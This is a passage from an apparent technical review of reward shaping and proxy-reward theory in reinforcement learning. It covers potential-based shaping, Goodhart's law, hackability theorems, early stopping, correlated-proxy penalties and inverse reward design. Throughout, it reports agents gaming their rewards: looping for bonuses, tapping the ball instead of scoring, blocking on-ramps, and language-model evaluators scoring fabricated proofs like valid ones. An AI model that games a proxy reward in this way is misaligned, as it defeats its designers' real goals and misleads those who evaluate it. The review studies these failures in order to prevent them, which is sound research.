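r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

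Multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression. The two learners make the same corrections at every step, so their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. A learner that chooses by comparing the available actions, as nearly all do, will therefore behave the same way with either method.

So a potential of 0.05 for contact with the ball acts as an initial guess that being on the ball is worth an extra 0.05. If the guess is wrong, experience corrects it. A flat bonus of 0.05 per touch, by contrast, is part of the reward itself, so the more experience the player has, the more firmly it learns that touching the ball is rewarded. The equivalence also gives another reason why the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, because no reward can follow and zero is therefore the right guess.

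The best choice for Φ is V*, where V*(s) is the return that the best policy earns from state s. The reward for an action, including the bonus, is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). On average this is zero for the best action and negative for every other. If the soccer player is d steps from scoring, V* is 0.99ᵈ. A step toward the goal earns 0, and a wasted step loses 1 percent of V*. The player can therefore tell a good move from a bad one by the next reward alone, without looking further ahead.

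A designer who knew V* would not need learning, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of V*. Klassen describes two estimates from the 1999 paper. In a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes the intended way about four times in five, the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward for the remaining journey. In a second grid, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential is based on the share of subgoals still ahead. A soccer designer could similarly assign one potential to having the ball, a higher one to having it in the opponents' half, and the highest to having it in front of the goal. A player that lost the ball would then lose potential too, whereas the flat bonus for touching the ball includes no penalty for losing it.

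### Potentials that change during learning

A designer's first estimate may be poor, and it would be useful to improve it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the bonus uses each potential as it stood when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The proof is the same telescoping sum. The amount the agent gains on arriving at s′ at time t′ is the amount it gives up on leaving, so the terms still cancel and only the potential of the starting state remains.

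The potential can even keep changing indefinitely. Earlier researchers had assumed that it must settle, because it seemed that an agent couldn't finish learning while its rewards kept changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze by giving each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. The agent still learned the shortest route, of 41 steps, though it learned more slowly than an agent without the bonus. Wiewiora's equivalence fails here, however, because no set of initial estimates can account for later changes in the potential.

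*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns of an error that can occur in learning programs that store past steps and train on them repeatedly, as many modern ones do. If the potential has changed since a step took place, the program can recompute both terms of the bonus with the current potential. At that moment, the bonus is an ordinary one with a fixed potential. But if the program updates Φ(s′) and keeps the old value of Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost.

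### Turning any advice into a safe bonus

Potentials describe states, but people often give advice about actions, such as "move right or down" or "kick when you can". In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert such advice into potentials. Their learner trains a second table, Φ(s, a), on the negative of the advice reward and uses the table's changing entries as potentials. Once the table settles, the resulting bonus equals the original advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same because the bonus always had the potential-based form.

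There was reason to doubt this, because an agent that eventually receives the original bonus in full should also have the original incentives to exploit it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The sum still telescopes, but the potential now depends on the action as well as the state, so the leftover term −Φ(s, a) differs between actions and can change the agent's choice. Harutyunyan and colleagues had taken this leftover to be the table's initial value, which they set to zero, but that is true only for the first step of learning. At every later step, the leftover is the table's current value.

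Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, and making it explore more didn't help. Adding the current value of Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent compared actions restored the guarantee, but then even good advice slowed learning, because it kept making the entries in the second table more negative. The correction therefore subtracted more from an advised action than the earlier bonuses had added to it.

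Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary estimates from the base reward, and separately learns how much advice reward each action leads to. To choose an action, it multiplies the advice estimate by a weight and adds the result to the ordinary estimate. The weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that the advice has no influence, and the agent can learn the best policy for the base reward however bad the advice was. In the four-square grid the method worked with both good and bad advice. However, the researchers chose the number of episodes to suit the advice, and a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose it as well; the best settings were 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good.

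A designer can also fade out a flat bonus directly. Once the bonus for touching the ball reaches zero, scoring is the best policy again. But a player that has spent its training tapping the ball may never have scored a goal. It then faces the same sparse reward that the bonus was supposed to help with, and if it has also stopped exploring, it may never find a better policy. The bonus has to fade slowly enough for the player to learn from it, but end early enough that the player can still learn to score.

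### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work deals with exploration bonuses, which usually depend on the agent's whole history and so can't be written as a simple potential. Forbes and colleagues describe their earlier method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent these bonuses during an episode and takes them all back on the last step. A more general version can take back each bonus after a fixed delay.

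Since later rewards count for less, a later penalty has to be bigger than the bonus it cancels. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 a thousand steps later takes a penalty of about 23,000. This may partly explain why these two methods did poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent needs a long series of correct moves to score at all. Forbes and colleagues found that neither they nor the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues did better there than an ordinary exploration bonus with no guarantee.

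Their new method does better by imposing a weaker condition. The best actions must remain tied for best and every worse action must remain worse, but the bonuses need not add up to the same amount for every policy. The method adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change that order. The ideal version needs the true values of the actions, which the agent is still trying to learn. The working version uses the agent's own estimates instead, so its protection in the middle of training is only as good as those estimates.

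Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to compute the potential. The model divides a task into subgoals and scores each state from 0 to 1 for progress on the current one. They argue that the model can be wrong about any state without changing the best policy. There is no such guarantee when a language model's score is used directly as a reward.

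The idea is sound, but two details of their version weaken the guarantee. The first is that their formula uses the old subgoal for both halves of the bonus, even on the step where the subgoal changes. Suppose a soccer player completes "reach the ball" with a score of 1, and the same state scores 0.2 for the next subgoal, "take it to the goal". The player has earned credit for a potential of 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so the player keeps the difference as a flat bonus for completing the subgoal. If the player can cause the planner to set the same subgoal again, it may be able to collect this bonus repeatedly. Using the new subgoal's score for the state the player has just reached would remove the bonus.

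The other detail is the potential of the final state, which Grześ's condition requires to be zero. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a task with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a return of 0.71 for the best policy. It would have been −0.1 if the final state's potential had been zero. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, but a potential of −3 in the final state would have made it better never to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 can't go negative, but they could still favour one ending over another, for instance if the model gave a high score to a state in which the task had just failed.

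### What the guarantee leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't ensure that an agent finds it sooner. Wiewiora's equivalence explains why. Shaping acts like an initial guess at the agent's value estimates, and a bad guess can make learning slower than no guess. He notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

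Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set Φ equal to V* in a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose estimates all started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 hadn't settled after 100,000 steps. When the estimates start too high, each action the agent tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries all the others before returning to the right one. When they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, so it tends to stick with that action.

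Müller and Kudenko also point out that a smoothly rising potential can penalise real progress. Suppose Φ is the fraction of the pitch that the ball has covered and γ is 0.99. At the halfway line, a step that raises Φ from 0.5 to 0.504 earns 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5, or about −0.001. On a 105-metre pitch, a step from there is penalised if it advances the ball by less than about 53 centimetres, and this threshold rises closer to the goal. The penalties cancel in the long run, but an agent early in training learns from the next few rewards and may learn to stop advancing.

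Researchers have some theory about when shaping helps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes an analysis by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong based on the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. When good shaping makes this horizon short, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task. But such results need much stronger assumptions than the theorem about best policies, which holds even for a potential chosen at random.

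The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent behaves while it is learning. A high potential for reaching the ball could lead a physical robot to charge at it through the other players, perhaps many times before its estimates improve. If the base reward doesn't penalise collisions, the finished policy may include them too. Training may also end while the robot is still tapping the ball, if the designer runs out of time or money.

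Potential-based shaping also cannot correct a wrong base reward, such as the game's score in the boat race. OpenAI could have added a potential for progress around the track, and the boat might then have taken longer to discover the lagoon. But the advantage of circling there over racing would have been exactly as large as before, so a learner good enough to find the best policy would still have circled.

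## Theory of proxies: when the goal itself is mismeasured

A designer who wants a soccer team to win might reward it only for scoring. The team could then learn to send every player forward and lose 6–5. Potential-based shaping can't fix this, because the goal count is the wrong target. The theory of proxies covers when such a reward does harm and what a designer who can't write down the true objective can do about it.

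### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form is the effect of noise described earlier, where the top scorer of a single match was probably lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest form to overcome, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

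Noise is a mild problem only if very large errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. With bell-curve errors, Goodhart's law is weak. But if the scoring software mistakenly records 500 goals once in ten thousand matches, the top score among a million players will almost certainly be a glitch, and choosing the player with that score is no better than choosing at random. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, in which further optimisation makes the expected result worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, offer a version that doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

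The ball-touching player illustrates the extremal form. This form can arise because the designer's rule only roughly fit ordinary matches, or because the rule was right for ordinary matches but a different one applies elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but acting directly on the measure breaks the correlation. Skilful players touch the ball more and score more, because skill produces both. A player that touches the ball more without becoming more skilful won't score more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models, where informative answers tend to be long and good, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better.

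The adversarial form needs someone else with different goals. If opponents learn that a soccer team earns reward for possession, they can let it pass the ball around its own half while they guard their goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also class the cobra effect as adversarial, because the people breeding snakes had their own reasons for doing so.

A designer's progress heuristic usually fails in the extremal and causal ways together. The learner leaves the range of ordinary play, and it acts on the measure directly instead of merely being selected by it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the mistake more simply. People's rewards often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The paper constructs an example in which even a slight mixture leads to very poor performance as measured by the true reward.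 A flat bonus for touching the ball creates this kind of mixture, because it treats a means to scoring as partly an end.

### Rewards that leave something out

The team that scores five and concedes six has a reward that covers attack but omits defence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions of this kind. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all grow at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

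One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the utility rises until all four attributes equal 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is only 10 at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 each and the others are at 0. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1, but the utility has fallen to 14.1, below the 16 it started at. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell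 plot every possible pair of rewarded attributes, and each pair eventually leaves the designers worse off.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce this condition. For example, the last bit of defence is worth more to a team than another striker. If a unit of attack were always worth exactly a unit of defence, the robot could trade one for the other forever without losing utility, and the theorem would not apply.

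The theorem describes the end of a complete optimisation and can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins. The size of the loss also depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. A soccer match lasts ninety minutes and a team can concede only so many goals, so the loss is limited, whereas a robot that neglects the safety of spectators can do much more harm. Wang and colleagues restate the problem of omissions for language models as one of compression. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same score because the evaluator discards whatever distinguishes them.

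Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy. At the start of the recommender example, it is right to reward revenue and engagement, because an extra unit of either uses a seventh as much of the resource limit as an extra unit of diversity. This stops being right when all four attributes reach 5, and a designer who stops the system there gets the full 20.

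Revision works only if the person knows which attributes currently matter most and can react before the robot has changed too much. The robot must also be efficient, giving up diversity only to gain revenue or engagement. Switching the robot off immediately provides the best guarantee if it might destroy any amount of diversity for a negligible gain.

### How rare a safe proxy is

A designer might instead look for a proxy that is cruder than the true reward but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can reduce the true return.

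Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning both other rooms, though it is worth less to the owner. Whether it is safe to ignore differences in value depends on their size. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together but earns less.

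The reward that omits the kitchen is a safe proxy when the robot makes definite choices, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic one day in ten then earns an average of 0.1 a day, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing, even though the owner would much prefer the clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the policies include all the stochastic ones (those that may choose actions at random), two unhackable rewards must either rank all policies identically or include one that is indifferent between all of them. The proof uses a policy's visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so a reward function acts like an arrow pointing in the direction in which the return rises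 fastest. If two arrows point even slightly apart, some small change in behaviour increases one return and reduces the other. Such a change is always possible because stochastic policies can vary by small amounts in every direction.

Adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the reward by a positive number passes this test, because neither changes the ranking of policies. Restricting the choice to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't make a useful unhackable proxy possible. Skalse and colleagues show that one does exist when the list of policies is finite.

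*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this last result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies with different counts. Any reward that isn't indifferent between the policies must rise along the line in one direction or the other, so two such rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the opposite order. This exception is easy to rule out and leaves the wider conclusions intact.

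The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. A soccer player might have a perfect reward for winning but practise in a simulator that gets the bounce of the ball wrong. On any policy set with room for small variations, an imperfect model that distinguishes between policies at all either gives the same ranking as the real environment or reverses the order of at least one pair. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that ensure a safe proxy reward don't ensure a safe model.

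These theorems set a very strict standard, because one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no learner would ever come across it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the policy that results from training is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They point out that a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually harmless, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, solving climate change might have a high true reward, but an agent learning to wash dishes won't happen to do it. They suggest counting only misrankings above some minimum size, or weighting them by how likely they are to come up in training. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but leaves open how much harm a typical proxy does.

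### Why performance rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to follow a learner as it trains. For example, each time a soccer player gets the ball near the goal, it can shoot, pass to a team-mate in a better position, or wait. For the team, a shot is worth 4, a pass 5 and waiting 0. But the designer has overvalued the player's own goals, so the written reward is 5 for a shot and 4 for a pass.

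| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot, pass and wait equally often | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Shoot 56% of the time, pass 44% | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| Always shoot | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Always pass | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The player starts by choosing actions at random. Its written reward rises fastest if it waits less and shoots and passes more, with shooting increasing faster than passing. This also helps the team. Once the player stops waiting altogether, it shoots 56 percent of the time and passes the rest. From there, it can raise its written reward only by replacing passes with shots, and as it does, the true reward falls from 4.44 to 4.

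In general, the possible visit counts form a many-sided solid, called a polytope, with a corner for each deterministic policy that no mixture of others can match. A learner that takes the steepest route travels straight until it hits the surface, then has to turn. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction and raises the risk that the true reward will start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards as the angle between their arrows, after removing any component that can't affect the ranking of policies. In the soccer example, this angle is about 22 degrees.

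Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls. They generated grids, cliffs, trees and random environments, and blended each true reward with a second random reward to make a series of proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of these experiments. Because these proxies were artificial, the figure for rewards that people write could be higher or lower.

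*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a family of output distributions controlled by a single setting, the strength of optimisation. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. A designer who can measure the true reward and finds the peak therefore doesn't need to look for a second one.

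Usually the designer can't measure the true reward at every step, so Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs only a bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the soccer example, the gain drops to about 19 percent of its initial rate when the player stops waiting, and 0.19 is the sine of 11 degrees. A designer who thinks the proxy might be off by more than 11 degrees should therefore stop there, with a true reward of 4.44.

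The rule prevented the fall in all of their experiments. But it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the bound could begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be improving. If the soccer designer's written reward had been right, stopping would have left the player with 4.56 instead of 5. In the experiments, early stopping lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, and it lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward.

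The other difficulty is that the rule may offer no protection if the true reward lies outside the bound θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, where a designer can get them. Even then, stopping early can only select a policy that the learner would have reached anyway during training. The soccer player does best by always passing, and training on the wrong reward would never produce that policy.

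### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines some ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the objective under that behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the objective is to keep commutes short. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people are driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. Cars trained on this proxy blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

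Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. These definitions exclude rewards unrelated to the task and mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's.

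This changes whether always shooting counts as reward hacking for the soccer player. Its true reward of 4 is an improvement over the 3 earned by a player that acts at random. But suppose the designer already has a player that shoots 48 percent of the time, passes 48 percent and waits 4 percent, for a true reward of 4.32. Under that policy, the written reward has a correlation of 0.53 with the true one, so it qualifies as a proxy, and always shooting, which lowers the true reward to 4, is now reward hacking.

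Their theorem gives a minimum for how much the new policy improves on the base policy:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. The formula applies only if the base policy sometimes does each thing the new policy does. The designer can compute everything on the right from the proxy, given an estimate of r, so Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ̃√(1 − r²) × √χ².

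With this penalty, the best soccer policy is to shoot 57 percent of the time, pass 43 percent and never wait. Its true reward is 4.43, a little better than the base policy's 4.32 and well above the 4 for always shooting. The agent has stopped waiting, which is useless under both rewards, and has mostly kept the base policy's balance between shooting and passing, which the two rewards rank differently.

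It matters that the penalty applies to visits because, in a task with many steps, small changes in action can add up to a large change in where the agent ends up. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually penalise changes in the choice of action instead. Laidlaw and colleagues show the problem with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action choices alone fail to guarantee a minimum true reward in general.

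They tested the method in five settings. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
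| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In every simulation, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty fixed this. However, these results use the best of several penalty strengths, which is harder to pick for a designer who can't observe the true reward. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the penalised agent closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11 percent. The pandemic result shows a drawback of the method. If good behaviour is very different from the base policy's, a penalty for leaving that policy rules out most of the good behaviour along with the bad. A soccer designer whose only base policy is random play therefore has little to gain from keeping the robot close to it.

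Laidlaw and colleagues don't promise improvement either. The agent can always fall back on the base policy, so it needn't do worse, but they show that it is hard in general to guarantee it will do better.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a refined method that considers every true reward with the given correlation to the proxy, finds the worst one for each policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible against it. The resulting penalty is similar to that of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it subtracts the part of the shift that the proxy's own gain accounts for. In the soccer example, always shooting could do up to 0.40 worse than the base policy according to the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues. The formula of Liu and colleagues lowers that limit to 0.32, which equals the actual loss. In the paper's experiments,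 the new method had better worst-case rewards than the original. Like the original, it depends on the base policy, because a correlation measured on that policy's behavior places no limit on how bad other behavior might be.

Another approach is to correct the proxy using feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for a written reward and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but the repaired reward could still misrank pairs of policies, which Skalse and colleagues count as hacking.

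### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) leave the reward as it is and change how the agent interprets it. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. An agent that knows those situations can treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and can be unsure about everything the designer never considered.

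Suppose a designer develops a soccer robot in a simulator that contains only players, a ball and a pitch, using a reward that doesn't cover spectators. On a real pitch, a child wanders between the robot and the ball. A robot that follows its reward literally has no incentive to avoid the child. But adding a heavy penalty for hitting children would have produced exactly the same behaviour in the simulator, so we can't tell from its omission whether the reward should include it.

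Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV).

V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The agent draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case return across the sample. The robot would go round the child, because some of the plausible rewards carry a large penalty for a collision and none carries one for the detour.

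"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small maps where a robot had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The test maps added lava, which the training maps didn't contain. A robot that took its reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but lava looked like grass on one and like the target on the other. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the one using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified correctly.

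Both tests gave the robot a label for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had to work from 50 raw measurements, with no label for lava. The method still worked well when the designer defined the reward directly on the measurements. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target, and the robot would then have no reason to be uncertain about it.

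Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this kind of caution makes their robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones, so it would go around a giant pot of gold. They suggest having the robot ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities it considers. They considered only rewards that are weighted sums of measured features, and their calculations required solving a planning problem many times, which would be slow in a task as large as soccer.

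A more basic limit of inverse reward design is that it assumes the written reward works in training. It is suited to rewards that work at first and fail somewhere new, but the ball-touching player fails in the environment its designer had in mind. The method would treat the tapping as an example of what the designer wanted and infer that the designer probably likes tapping.

It is unclear whether designers fit their rewards to particular situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) assumes that they do. Its designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, perhaps one for attacking drills and another for defending a corner, and the agent infers a single true reward that would explain them all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes the opposite. In its model, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment,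 so an agent would learn nothing more about what the designer wanted from knowing where the designer tested the proxy.

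## Controlled experiments in small simulated tasks

The shaping theorem is about which policy is best, but it doesn't cover whether an agent will find that policy. Researchers have studied that question in small simulated worlds, where they know the true objective exactly and can change one part of the reward while keeping everything else the same.

### One distance signal, two kinds of bonus

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained 160 agents to cross a grid. They pre-registered the study, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs began. The two tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A barrier with a single opening lies between the two corners, and its position changes from episode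 to episode. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), or about 0.94 for an agent that takes 20 steps.

The agents had no memory and saw only the squares around them, in a 7-by-7 grid in some runs and a 5-by-5 grid in others. They trained for three million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Each condition had ten runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

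Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave agents the same information about distance in one of two forms. Both used the potential Φ = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start, so Φ is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Some agents received the potential-based bonus for Φ, with γ = 0.99. Others received a one-sided bonus, which rewarded any rise in Φ but did not penalize a fall. The bicycle agent that circled its starting point also had a one-sided bonus.

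None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar had the trained agents always take their preferred action, the agents went in loops in at least 99.7 percent of episodes. In an episode that ran out of time, they collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in one-sided bonus, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the potential-based version.

The loops earned more reward than completing the task. Stepping to the next square and back takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice and each turn takes two actions. Each trip earns at most 1/D, or 0.118, and repeating it for a whole episode would earn at most 6.4, so the agents must have found longer loops that spent less of their time turning. For example, going three squares towards the goal and three squares back takes ten actions and can earn about 11.5 in 324 steps, or about 3.7 after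 discounting. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns at most 1 in bonus and less than 1 for arriving.

The potential-based bonus had no such loophole, because its discounted total for an episode was always close to 1, whatever the agent did. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can create the same loophole by favouring longer episodes.

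### Straight lines and dead ends

A distance reward can also mislead an agent when looping brings no extra reward. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, rewarded agents at the end of each episode, giving 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise the negative of the remaining distance. Reaching the goal still gave the highest reward. But an agent in a maze may have to move away from the goal before reaching it, and every small change to its current route may lower its reward. Its policy is then a local optimum, better than all its close variants but worse than some quite different policy.

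In the point maze, all five agents trained this way learned to run into a dead-end corridor near the goal, and none ever reached the goal. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze got stuck behind the dividing wall.

Agents can also get stuck in tasks without walls. In one such task, an agent had to switch on pixels in a 13-by-13 grid to match a pattern, and its distance from the goal was the number of wrong pixels. An untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, which usually makes the match worse, so agents learned to stop switching them. They never made progress after that, although they could have completed the pattern without ever moving further from the goal. In a similar building task in *Minecraft*, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

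Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts with the same start and goal. The reward for a failed attempt is its end point's distance from the other attempt's end point minus its distance from the goal, capped at zero. So if both attempts end in the same dead end, that spot earns a lower reward than places further away. The agent also ignores the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt succeeded or the two ended within a set distance of each other. All five agents solved the point maze with this method, but in very long U-shaped mazes it worked only when the researchers chose the set distance carefully.

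Trott and colleagues' distance reward wasn't potential-based, so the problem might have come from the distance measure or from the way they gave the reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar separated the two possible causes by giving some agents a potential based on the shortest path around the barrier and others one based on straight-line distance.

The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, where 1 would mean success from the start. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned.

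| Bonus | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) |
| Potential, straight line | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) |
| Potential, shortest path | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| One-sided, straight line | 0.00 (10) | Not tested | 0.00 (10) | Not tested |

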